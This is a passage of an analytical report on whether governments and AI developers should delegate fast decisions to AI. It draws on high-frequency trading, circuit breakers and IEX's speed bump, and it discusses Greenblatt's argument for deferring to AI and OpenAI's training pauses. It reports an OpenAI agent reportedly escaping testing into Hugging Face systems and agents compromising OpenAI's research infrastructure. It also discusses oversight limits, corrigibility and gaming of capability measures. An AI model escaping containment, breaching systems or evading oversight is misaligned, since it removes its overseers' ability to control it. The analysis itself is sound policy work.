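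Goldhaber himself worries that advisors might flatter their users, that people might be unable to tell whether the advice was wise, and that the companies that build the advisors might bias it. He also expects many groups to falsely claim to offer truthful AI. Two of his other doubts bear directly on the delegation trap. Relying on wise advisors could start a slippery slope that ends with people losing power, and trustworthy advisors may take longer to build than merely clever ones. He thinks evaluations, audits and shared institutions could help, but he is not sure that people can overcome these problems. He does not mention correlated errors, which shared methods would make more likely.

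### A channel for AI incidents

Rivals can gain time without better predictions if they can tell each other what has happened. On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". After President Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

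Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese research centre, gives an example of why sustained communication matters. An OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an American agent similarly entered a Chinese network, Chinese officials might have to decide quickly whether it was an attack. A prompt call from Washington could give them a reason to wait.

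How much a call helps depends on whether officials believe it. Suppose they initially see a 30 percent chance that an intrusion is deliberate. Suppose also that the rival promptly reports 80 percent of its accidents and falsely claims an accident after half of its deliberate attacks. A call would then lower the chance of an attack to about 21 percent, while no call would raise it to about 52 percent. Once a channel exists, silence becomes alarming, so a slow or badly staffed channel could make matters worse.

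So far, the two governments have announced few details. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. By 17 November, the governments still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

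In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the talks to stay narrow and technical and to include real experts, because a 2024 meeting in Geneva stalled. Such talks could help with accidents, but they would not help a government that wants to exploit a quarrel, since neither side has any reason to announce the quarrel.

### Three days' notice in the twelve-hour case

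Suppose an AI forecaster tells the government three days in advance that the two rival powers are likely to split. The six teams then have time to establish the 40 facts themselves instead of starting from the advisor's claims, even though establishing a fact takes six hours and checking a claim takes only 1.5. If each team works twelve hours a day, together they can establish 36 facts before the split. They finish the other four in the first six hours of the window, which leaves ministers six hours to discuss what to do.

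The government would have used AI only as an alarm. People would have gathered the information and drawn up the options, so ministers could have refused the AI advisor's plan without missing the opportunity. This is the best answer so far to the claim that people can use brief opportunities only by delegating. It works only if most of the facts exist three days early. Analysts can count a country's fuel reserves before its alliance breaks, but they cannot confirm a troop withdrawal that has not begun.

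The alarm will also sometimes be false. Suppose the forecaster checks for a split every three days, and a useful one occurs once in a decade. If 1 percent of its checks give a false alarm, the teams will do three days of unnecessary work about 12 times in that decade, which is a small burden. If 10 percent do, there will be about 120 false alarms for one real split. The teams would spend a tenth of their time responding to false alarms and would probably stop taking alarms seriously. Asking for earlier notice tends to produce more false alarms, because the signs are fainter.

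The harm from a false alarm depends even more on how a government responds to it. Sending analysts to the archives wastes a few days, but putting bombers on alert can frighten the other side into doing the same. Governments could therefore let AI warnings start an investigation automatically while requiring evidence from people before any military step.

A harder problem is that rivals can buy the same forecaster. If a third power also learns of the split three days early, it may send its own offer on the first day, and the race to make the first offer simply starts sooner. News of the forecast might also reach the two partners, who could repair their alliance or break it early.

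Before the early 1980s, Soviet radars could give about 13 minutes' warning of American intercontinental missiles. New radars and satellites had raised this to about 30 minutes by 1983. By Soviet calculations, the Pershing II missile then cut the warning of a first strike on Moscow to about eight minutes, less than before the improvements.

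## Stock exchanges that gave up the race for speed

Better warning gives a government more time only until its rivals speed up too. Some stock exchanges have instead tried to make speed less valuable. Share trading is a useful comparison because firms handed their fastest decisions to machines, and exchanges and regulators later slowed some of those machines down.

People handled most trades in the 1990s, but computers now handle almost all of them. High-frequency trading firms use automated systems that buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. According to International Banker's *Could High-Frequency Trading Slow Down the Real Economy?* (2026), these systems increasingly use AI, but the race for speed began with much simpler programs.

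### Why every firm had to automate

A market maker is a firm that constantly offers to buy and sell a share and earns the small gap between the two prices. Suppose it is offering to sell at £10.00 when news makes the share worth £10.05. It has to withdraw the offer before somebody buys at the old price. Economists call trading against outdated offers latency arbitrage. If the market maker relies on a person while its rivals' computers react in milliseconds (thousandths of a second), it will lose 5p a share every time this happens, so it has to automate or leave the business.

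*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) measured how competition affected one high-speed trade. A futures contract in Chicago and a fund in New York both follow the S&P 500 index of American shares. When one price moves first, a trader can profit from the gap until the other catches up. The gap typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. A person needs around 200 milliseconds to react to even a simple signal, so people were already too slow in 2005.

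Competition had made the opportunities about 14 times shorter, but the typical profit from each hardly changed, at about 0.08 index points per unit traded. Buying speed therefore changed who got the money, and no firm could stop buying it. In 2010 a company finished a roughly $300 million cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13.

This is better evidence than the thought experiments for the claim that rivalry shortens openings. But acting on these openings takes almost no judgment. Every firm that sees the gap knows what to do, so being first is nearly all that matters. A government that learns of a split between two powers still has to work out whether the split is real and whether to get involved.

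### Races on the London exchange

Ordinary market records leave out failed orders, so researchers could not see who had lost a race. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used nine weeks of messages to the London Stock Exchange from autumn 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel.

The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). These margins were so small that random delays inside the exchange's computers let the message that arrived second win about 4 percent of races.

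The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22 percent of trading volume in these shares. Six firms won 82 percent of the races. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending latency arbitrage would cut investors' cost of trading immediately by 17 percent, and that this arbitrage is worth about $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets.

Automation also brought large benefits. Aquilina and colleagues say that electronic trading has on the whole made trading cheaper. The *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020), from the American stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, found that algorithmic trading improved markets in normal conditions, though some types may make periods of stress worse. Trading firms could also see quickly whether their machines made money, because there were hundreds of races a day in a single share.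 A foreign ministry that handed its decisions to an AI advisor would have far fewer results by which to judge it.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and then largely recovered in little more than half an hour. The joint report by the SEC and the futures regulator traced the fall to an automated program that was selling about $4.1 billion of S&P 500 futures in a market already under strain. The program set its selling rate by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

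Duffy (2010), the head of the Chicago exchange company CME Group, told the Senate that at the end of the fall, the futures dropped 12.75 points, more than 1 percent, in about half a second. An automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds so that buyers could return. The futures recovered when trading resumed, while the stock market, which had no such safeguard, kept falling, according to CME Group. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000, because market makers had left placeholder offers at prices they never expected anyone to accept.

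CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, and one episode cannot prove that the pause caused the recovery. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

More than 80 percent of the American financial advisers in a survey that June blamed overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading for the crash. *The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed futures records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause it and had traded in the same way on the three previous days. Behaviour that was harmless in a calm market helped to make the crash worse without any machine having to malfunction, so a government could not have found the danger by testing each firm's program separately.

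No person could have decided to pause the market in that half second. People had set the conditions for a pause months or years earlier, and a machine applied them. They delegated the decision to stop trading, and it is much easier to specify in advance when to stop than how to trade well.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of trading in American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened that day. A technician copied the code to seven servers but missed an eighth, which still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the old function's switch, so orders for the new programme turned on the old function on the eighth server.

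Knight had also moved the counter this function used to check whether an order was complete, so the server kept sending orders long after it had bought or sold what customers wanted. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into four million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second, and Knight lost about $10 million a minute.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff then watched a huge position build up, but their monitoring screen did not show the firm's limits. When the technology team tried to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which made those servers run the old function too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect from the market.

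The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. At the morning's average pace, the position would have passed the limit in less than a second. Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, Knight's managers learned too late that they should switch the system off.

The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the disaster. Knight would have lost little by joining the new programme a day late. If a day's participation was worth $100,000 (an invented figure), waiting for the check was worthwhile if the chance of a $460 million loss exceeded about one in 4,600.

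### Circuit breakers

Five weeks after the crash of May 2010, the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares in the S&P 500, and in September it extended them to about a thousand large companies and some funds. If a share's price changed by 10 percent within five minutes, every American market had to pause trading in it for five minutes. Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC Issues Report on May 6 2010* (2010) quotes this rule from the official report. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, stressed in FOW's *Circuit breakers come into force on US stocks and options* that all markets would pause together, giving buyers and sellers time to return.

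These breakers acted only after somebody had traded at a bad price. A later system, limit up-limit down, blocks such trades before they happen. Exchanges set a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes, according to SIFMA (2020), a trade association for the securities industry. With a 5 percent band and an average of $50, nobody can trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes so people can look for the cause.

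Pauses can also cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, an investment manager saw some exchange-traded funds fall 40 percent in the first ten minutes of trading, while many of the shares those funds held had not yet begun to trade. He tried to buy, but prices recovered before he could type his orders, he told InvestmentNews (*SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*). The DESK's *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight* cites a Bank of England view that when the pound crashed in October 2016, pauses at CME may have made the fall worse elsewhere. Traders who cannot sell in one market may sell in another, or stop trading because they no longer know the right price.

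### A delay of 350 microseconds

IEX, an American exchange that opened in 2016, slows orders in normal trading as well as in emergencies. Its speed bump, a coil of optical fibre, delays each incoming order by 350 microseconds.

1. The price of a share changes on another exchange.
2. A fast trader sends IEX an order to trade at the old price, and the order enters the coil.
3. IEX receives the new price without passing it through the coil, and updates offers that are linked to the market price.
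4. The fast trader's order arrives and finds that the outdated offer has gone.

IEX's 350-microsecond delay is 35 to 70 times as long as the typical winning margin in London, which was 5 to 10 microseconds. Since 2020, IEX has also offered an order type called D-Limit. According to Markets Media, IEX's software predicts when a price is about to change and moves these orders out of the way.

IEX's delay does not bring people back into individual trades. A person would need more than 500 times as long just to react, and the exchange uses the time for another automated decision. Investors benefit because the exchange's machine protects them from other traders' machines, under rules that people had time to examine.

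Traders have increasingly chosen the slower exchange. IEX reported that it handled 5.6 percent of all trading on American stock exchanges in the first half of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, it reported a share of 8.6 percent, and 13.5 percent for S&P 500 companies during the trading day. These figures exclude the large amount of trading that takes place off exchanges. They show that an exchange can slow orders down and still grow, but they don't measure how much money the delay saves investors.

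Citadel Securities, one of the largest high-frequency traders, went to court to stop IEX from opening a similar exchange for options, which are contracts to buy or sell at a set price. On 29 May 2026, a federal appeals court rejected the challenge. Bloomberg Government's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026) reports that the judges found substantial evidence that latency arbitrage harms the options market. The ruling allowed IEX to open the new exchange later that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Securities Loses Court Fight Over New IEX Options Venue* (2026).

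The race continues elsewhere. *Inside the TCP Packet Splitting Exploit* (Bawa, 2026) describes trading firms that sent part of an order to CME before they knew whether they wanted to trade, so that they could finish it sooner than a rival. The confirmed fines came to at least $145,000, which is trivial compared with the $5 billion a year at stake in shares alone.

### Auctions that make speed almost worthless

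Budish, Cramton and Shim think the race results from a flaw in how exchanges work. Exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Even if ten firms learn the same news at the same instant and have identical computers, one will be first and take the whole profit, no matter how fast they all become.

Their solution is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, then carries out the trades at a single price that balances supply and demand. Orders that arrive early in the interval have no advantage over those that arrive late.

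In the earlier example, a market maker was offering shares at £10.00 when news made them worth £10.05. If the news comes early in the interval, the market maker has time to withdraw the offer. If the market maker fails to do so, several rivals will bid against each other for the shares. The price rises towards £10.05, and most of the gain goes to the market maker instead of the fastest buyer.

A firm that is 5 microseconds faster than its rivals still gains if news arrives in the last 5 microseconds of a 100,000-microsecond interval, but that happens only once in 20,000 times. Few firms would pay for a new cable to get that advantage. In a letter to the American futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) added that batches should make small flash crashes less likely, because market makers could safely offer more shares at each price.

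There is much less evidence about batch auctions than about circuit breakers, because most exchanges still trade continuously. The 17 percent saving in London is an estimate of what batch auctions could achieve, not an observed result. Taiwan's stock exchange held auctions every few seconds until March 2020, then switched to continuous trading. Exchanges also have a reason to keep the race going, because they earn more from selling data and fast connections than from trading fees, as Budish says in a talk summarised in a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*.

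### When to let a fast window pass

A government can give up a fast window on its own, as Knight could have done by joining the new programme a day late. Suppose its AI advisor recommends an act that nobody can check before the deadline. Let *p* be the chance that the advice is right, *G* the gain if it is, and *L* the loss if it is wrong. If doing nothing costs nothing, acting unchecked is better than waiting only when

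p > L / (G + L)

If success gains 10 and an error loses 50, the advisor must be right more than 83 percent of the time. If a missed chance also does harm, for instance because a rival takes it, let *M* be the cost of missing it. The condition becomes

p > (L − M) / (G + L)

The table shows how accurate the advisor must be when success gains 10.

| Loss from an error | If missing the chance costs nothing | If missing the chance costs 20 |
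|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | Any accuracy |
| 50 | 83% | 50% |
| 200 | 95% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 97% |

Rivalry greatly lowers the accuracy required of an AI advisor when its errors would do moderate harm, but hardly at all when they could be disastrous. A government acting alone can therefore reasonably pass up a brief opportunity if a mistake might start a war, even when a rival would take it.

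Ministers seldom know *p*, the advisor's accuracy on such questions. If they think it is equally likely to be 95 percent or 65 percent, they should use the average, 80 percent, which is too low when an error loses 50. A rival may also create false openings for a government it knows will act in haste. If the advisor is right about 95 percent of real openings, but one opening in five is a trap it never detects, it will be right only 76 percent of the time. A government with a reputation for waiting gives its rivals less reason to set such traps.

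### Why joint restraint needs a common rule

Firms lose less by passing up brief opportunities when everyone does it, because much of the benefit of speed in trading, as in the military race to decide faster, comes from being faster than rivals. If every firm accepts the same delay, most lose little. But the fastest firms lose their advantage, and Citadel's lawsuit shows that they may fight to keep it. The country with the best AI advisors would have the same reason to reject a common delay.

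IEX grew without a rule for all exchanges because customers who were losing to faster traders could move to it. A government could copy this by leaving its own offers open for weeks, which might attract partners who dislike being rushed, but it could not make a rival's offers last longer. Circuit breakers depend even more on a common rule, since a pause in one market may send sellers to another.

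Exchanges can impose such rules because each has an owner who controls all access to it. Every order sent to IEX has to pass through the coil, so the exchange does not need to inspect traders' computers or rely on traders' promises. Regulators can also demand an exchange's records. Aquilina and colleagues had every message because British law let the financial regulator request them from the exchange. Even in finance, regulators' access has gaps. According to The DESK, no single American regulator could see most trading in both government bonds and the futures based on them.

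No owner can delay rival states' moves, and no regulator can read their messages. States can agree on delays, but they have to enforce them themselves. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, requires three months' notice from any country that wants to leave. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. When North Korea announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed it needed to wait only one more day. Other governments disputed this but could not keep North Korea in the treaty.

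Rivals cannot watch a cabinet deliberate, so an agreement is more likely to work if it delays something they can see, such as the departure of warships after an incident. Such a rule would not cover secret offers.

### Windows that do not return

A trader who misses a race in a large London share loses about £2 and can expect another race in about a minute. A government that ignores a split between two hostile powers may not see another for decades, so *M* could be large enough to justify acting on advice nobody has checked. Suppose success gains 10, an error loses 50, missing the chance loses 20, and the advisor is right 70 percent of the time. Acting then loses 8 on average (a gain of 7 minus a loss of 15), less than the 20 lost by waiting.

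However, such an opportunity often requires an act that is hard to undo, like the secret offer, so *L* rises along with *M*. The balance is different for a defensive act such as disconnecting a network under attack. Disconnecting it by mistake interrupts service for a few hours, whereas waiting could mean losing the network. Like a circuit breaker, such a defence can run automatically under limits that people set beforehand.

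In the twelve-hour case, ministers could adopt a rule against making any secret offer until their analysts have checked the advisor's claims. They could follow it and still make the offer in time, since the teams can finish in ten and a half hours. If they had only one hour, they would have to let the opportunity go or make an exception. To justify an exception, they would need to know how much they stood to lose by waiting, and they couldn't work that out in an hour without the AI advisor that recommended the offer. They could avoid relying on it for that judgment by deciding beforehand which losses would be serious enough to justify breaking the rule.

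## AI developers choosing between deferring to AI and slowing down

The companies that build the leading AI systems are also rivals, and they use their own AI to keep up with one another. Unlike trading firms, they have no exchange that can make them all wait. They could let AI systems take over most of their research, including the decisions about it, or they could agree to develop more capable systems more slowly. So far they have delegated a growing share of the work, and one of them has twice briefly paused some of its training.

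### How much of the research AI already does

In November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its AI agents finish research tasks without help. The agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, and 35 percent of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The estimated success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes's *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

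These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to give agents, and the mix of tasks changed during the year. Suppose agents always succeed at 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of coding tasks. If researchers delegate only coding at first and later make monitoring 39 percent of what they delegate, the average success rate rises from 25 to 46 percent without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI's agents have very probably improved as well, but the average does not show by how much.

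The figures also leave out the choice of what to work on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI agent to classify the outcomes and excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

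By October, OpenAI's agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. A researcher who spent eight hours reviewing this work would have about ten minutes for each hour of it. Much of it may not need reading, since an agent can spend hours watching an experiment run. In interviews, researchers still complained about the agents' judgment. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

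Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code, but that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The lab had seen no significant speed-up in its overall progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported.

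OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's figures are closer than they look, because OpenAI's is a share of delegated tasks and Google DeepMind's is a share of all code changes. If researchers delegated a quarter of their work and agents finished 46 percent of that unaided, AI would do about 12 percent of all the work without help, which matches the share of Google DeepMind's code changes that needed no human help. But a count of code changes gives a one-line fix the same weight as a major redesign, and it does not show whether the person who steered a change understood it.

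The best outside evidence on speed comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. But this was not a controlled experiment, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

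When researchers work faster, AI progress does not speed up by the same factor, because experiments also need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double overall progress. It disputes an Anthropic estimate that seems to imply they would have to work closer to 40 times as fast.

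If METR's estimate is right and AI explains all of the increase, a company that gave up AI assistance would fall behind by almost 11 months of progress at the old pace in a year. This is good evidence that refusing AI help would leave a company far behind, but weaker evidence that companies must stop checking the AI's work to keep up, since Anthropic's staff were still supervising it.

### Greenblatt's argument for deference

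Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* that as AI improves, avoiding deference to it becomes "increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible" for more and more decisions.

He uses "deference" to mean letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing and aligning their successors, manage outside dangers such as hostile states and rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. In full deference, people trust the AI with everything and could not contain it if it turned out to be badly misaligned. Deference can also be partial, as when people keep strategic decisions for themselves while AI systems run the technical research.

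The competitive argument for deferring to AI depends on speed. Greenblatt thinks AI systems about as capable as the best human experts might work more than 30 times as fast. If so, a company whose staff had to understand each step would work only as fast as they did, and a rival without that requirement would pull ahead. The cautious company would still rely on its own judgment, but it would lose its influence over what the leading AI systems were like.

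Greenblatt writes that deferring to AI in a rush "poses huge risks" and that buying more time for safety work would be much better. He thinks full deference is probably the best available strategy if a developer is highly rushed and cannot buy time, though he doesn't argue for this in the essay. His case is therefore mainly a reason to prepare for deference, and whether a developer should actually defer depends on whether it can still buy time.

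He would defer only when his best guess was that the AI would do better than the alternatives, and he warns that deferring at that point might eventually be extremely risky. Suppose deferring has a 60 percent chance of going well, while keeping people in charge has an 80 percent chance that falls by five percentage points a month as rivals catch up. After four months, the chances are equal, and deferring looks reasonable because of the rivals' progress, even though the AI is no more trustworthy than it was at the start.

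### Why he would choose the least capable AI that suffices

Greenblatt would defer to an AI only slightly more capable than it needs to be to automate safety research and strategy. He thinks this first system should be no more capable than top human experts. People can oversee such a system more easily on any given task, and he expects it to be less likely to have hidden goals. It would also do less damage if someone stole it.

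Greenblatt argues that deferring to a more capable AI would save little time, because people need months to prepare for safe deference in any case. Suppose preparation takes four months, and the work afterwards would take people 20 months. An AI that works 20 times as fast as people would finish that work in one month, for a total of five. One that works 500 times as fast would finish it in about a day, for a total of just over four. The faster AI saves less than a month, and it would save nothing if it took a month longer to make safe. With ten years of work to do, however, the slower AI would need six months and the faster one about a week, so the argument holds only if the remaining work is fairly small. Greenblatt adds that the less capable AI could study whether to hand over to a more capable one.

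Greenblatt acknowledges that an AI capable enough to defer to may also be close to superhuman. Running AI strategy means judging problems with little data and few past examples. If deference requires an AI that can learn from so little as well as a human expert can, that AI might quickly become superhuman once it had more data. He guesses that deference doesn't require this ability, but he is not confident.

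Another objection is that human experts disagree deeply about AI safety, so nobody knows what good judgment by an AI would look like. Greenblatt thinks that several thoughtful researchers who disagree would each probably do well enough, and that a plan run by people would face the same disagreements. He is right that the objection applies to people too. But people's mistakes develop slowly enough for others to notice them, while AI systems running at 50 times human speed would do four years' work in a month, leaving people much less time to notice the systems' mistakes.

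### AI systems that make their successors more trustworthy

The first system need not be perfect if it can improve on itself. Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference". An AI is in this basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to make its successors more so while avoiding catastrophe. It would also have to stay corrigible, accepting correction and shutdown by the people in charge, who would still make long-run choices such as how to govern the Earth.

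A simple calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose each system has a trustworthiness score out of 100, the basin begins at 60, and each generation is 20 percent further from 60 than the last, in the same direction. After ten generations, a system that starts at 65 leads to one that scores 91, while a system that starts at 55 leads to one that scores 29. The starting scores are only ten points apart, so a developer would need a very accurate test to distinguish the two systems. Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but he is not confident about how hard it is to reach. He also expects rushed developers to test badly.

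Staying in the basin takes work beyond making the AI more capable. Greenblatt calls this work a tax and measures it relative to the effort spent on capabilities. He thinks it could be negligible or more than ten times that effort. The table applies the tax to a period of rapid progress that would otherwise take three months, assuming that computing power and staff stay the same.

| Extra effort | Total time | Lead needed over an untaxed rival |
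|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 months | 0.3 months |
| 33% | 4 months | 1 month |
| 100% | 6 months | 3 months |
| 1,000% | 33 months | 30 months |

Greenblatt guesses that after a good start, and with a lead of perhaps one month, the AI systems would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the dangers. In this example, a month allows a tax of only a third. He thinks the systems could also gain time, for instance by negotiating with rivals or persuading governments to act. A common slowdown would help more directly, because nobody needs a lead over a rival under the same tax.

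### What OpenAI's pauses changed

In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down part of its training system and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning trains models by rewarding successful behaviour. On 7 August, OpenAI placed further restrictions on Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities.

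In the following week, computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but computing allocated to other models rose by 17 percent, which OpenAI said offset about 85 percent of the decline. Restricting one model may have reduced a particular danger, but these figures imply that total computing for this kind of training fell by only about 2 percent.

In a broader pause from 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it now trains these models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". A leading developer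 therefore stopped its most important work without first getting its rivals to agree, but an eleven-day pause is too short to show how far a year of restraint would set it back.

How long one company can slow down alone depends on its lead. If it is *L* months ahead and works at a fraction *s* of its rival's pace, it keeps the lead for

L / (1 − s)

months. A company three months ahead can stop completely for three months or work at half speed for six. A company with no lead falls behind at once, so a longer slowdown needs an agreement or a law.

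### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed such an agreement in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would agree to limit how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. According to Constantin, Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

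They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th word that actually came next, and there are *N* words, then

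perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. A company that had reached the limit could still reward a model for completing long tasks, which might make it better at research or hacking without making it better at predicting text. A limit based on several measures would be harder to get around, but also harder for rivals to agree on.

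Perplexity is also an awkward way to measure the gap between AI and people that Altman and Brockman want to limit. It measures how well a model predicts text, which does not show whether the model is better than a minister at negotiation or strategy.

The education writer Stephen Downes (2026) is more dismissive, calling the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits in a commentary with the same title. He has a point, because a limit with no number forbids nothing, and one that can be loosened may always be loosened in time for the next model. The requirement to demonstrate safeguards could still restrain developers if someone else decides whether they have met it.

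### What people would keep on each path

The four parts of real authority give different results for deference, a pause by one company, and agreed limits.

| | Full deference | Pause by one company | Agreed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | People know mainly what the AI tells them | Staff can investigate the problem themselves | Depends on measurements that outsiders can check |
| Options | The AI draws up the strategy | Staff decide what to fix | People can debate each threshold before anyone reaches it |
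| Refusal | Increasingly expensive | Costs part of the company's lead | Cheap while rivals comply |
| Reversal | Works only if the AI accepts correction and people notice the need for it | Easy to end or extend | Easy to loosen, but hard to tighten once a stronger model exists |

Doing without AI is already becoming harder for developers. In OpenAI's survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's staff for three months' access to the best agents. A company that made that trade would have fewer people left to take the work back from the agents.

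The main weakness of deferring to AI is that it would be hard to reverse. People could keep the legal right to intervene but no longer know when they should, as with Critch's automated chief executive. A corrigible AI would obey an order to stop, but someone would have to understand its strategy well enough to give the order. The AI systems Greenblatt describes could consult people, though he expects this to become too slow eventually.

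### Who would enforce a slower pace

Altman and Brockman do not say who would check that companies obeyed the limits, or what would happen to one that broke them. METR's experience at Anthropic shows how hard the checking could be. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR had seen a private version of the company's report and much other confidential data, far more information than a rival would have.

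METR published this review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it assessed. At 1.9 times the old rate, a company could make as much progress in that time as it used to make in about seven months. Inspectors would therefore need access during training. They would also need to examine all of a company's computing, because OpenAI's researchers moved much of theirs to other models when Astra was restricted.

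Companies can invite inspectors, but only governments can compel every company in a country to admit them. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki called in September for mandatory safety rules as well as a voluntary slowdown. Altman told the UN Security Council that month that countries should adopt shared standards. But governments are rivals too, and a country that restrained its own companies would want proof that others were doing the same.

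### Whether slowing down would itself depend on AI

A developer that must prove its safeguards are adequate will probably use AI for much of the work. OpenAI hopes that an automated researcher could also work on safety. Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August relies partly on Claude's own ratings. People might therefore slow down but still rely on an AI to judge when it is safe to resume.

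How much this choice matters depends on what developers ask the AI to do. If it reports a flaw in a safeguard, staff can reproduce the flaw, so the AI is a narrow aid whose work people can verify. Staff cannot verify a report of no flaws this way. Suppose a system has five serious flaws and the AI has a 90 percent chance of finding each, independently of the others. It will find all five only 59 percent of the time. Extra months would let developers plant known flaws to test the AI, bring in outside testers and study what the AI missed.

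Under full deference, the AI would also decide the pace of development, since Greenblatt includes choosing when to advance capabilities among its strategic tasks. The AI might slow down more wisely than competing companies would, but people could no longer use a slowdown to check whether its judgment was good.

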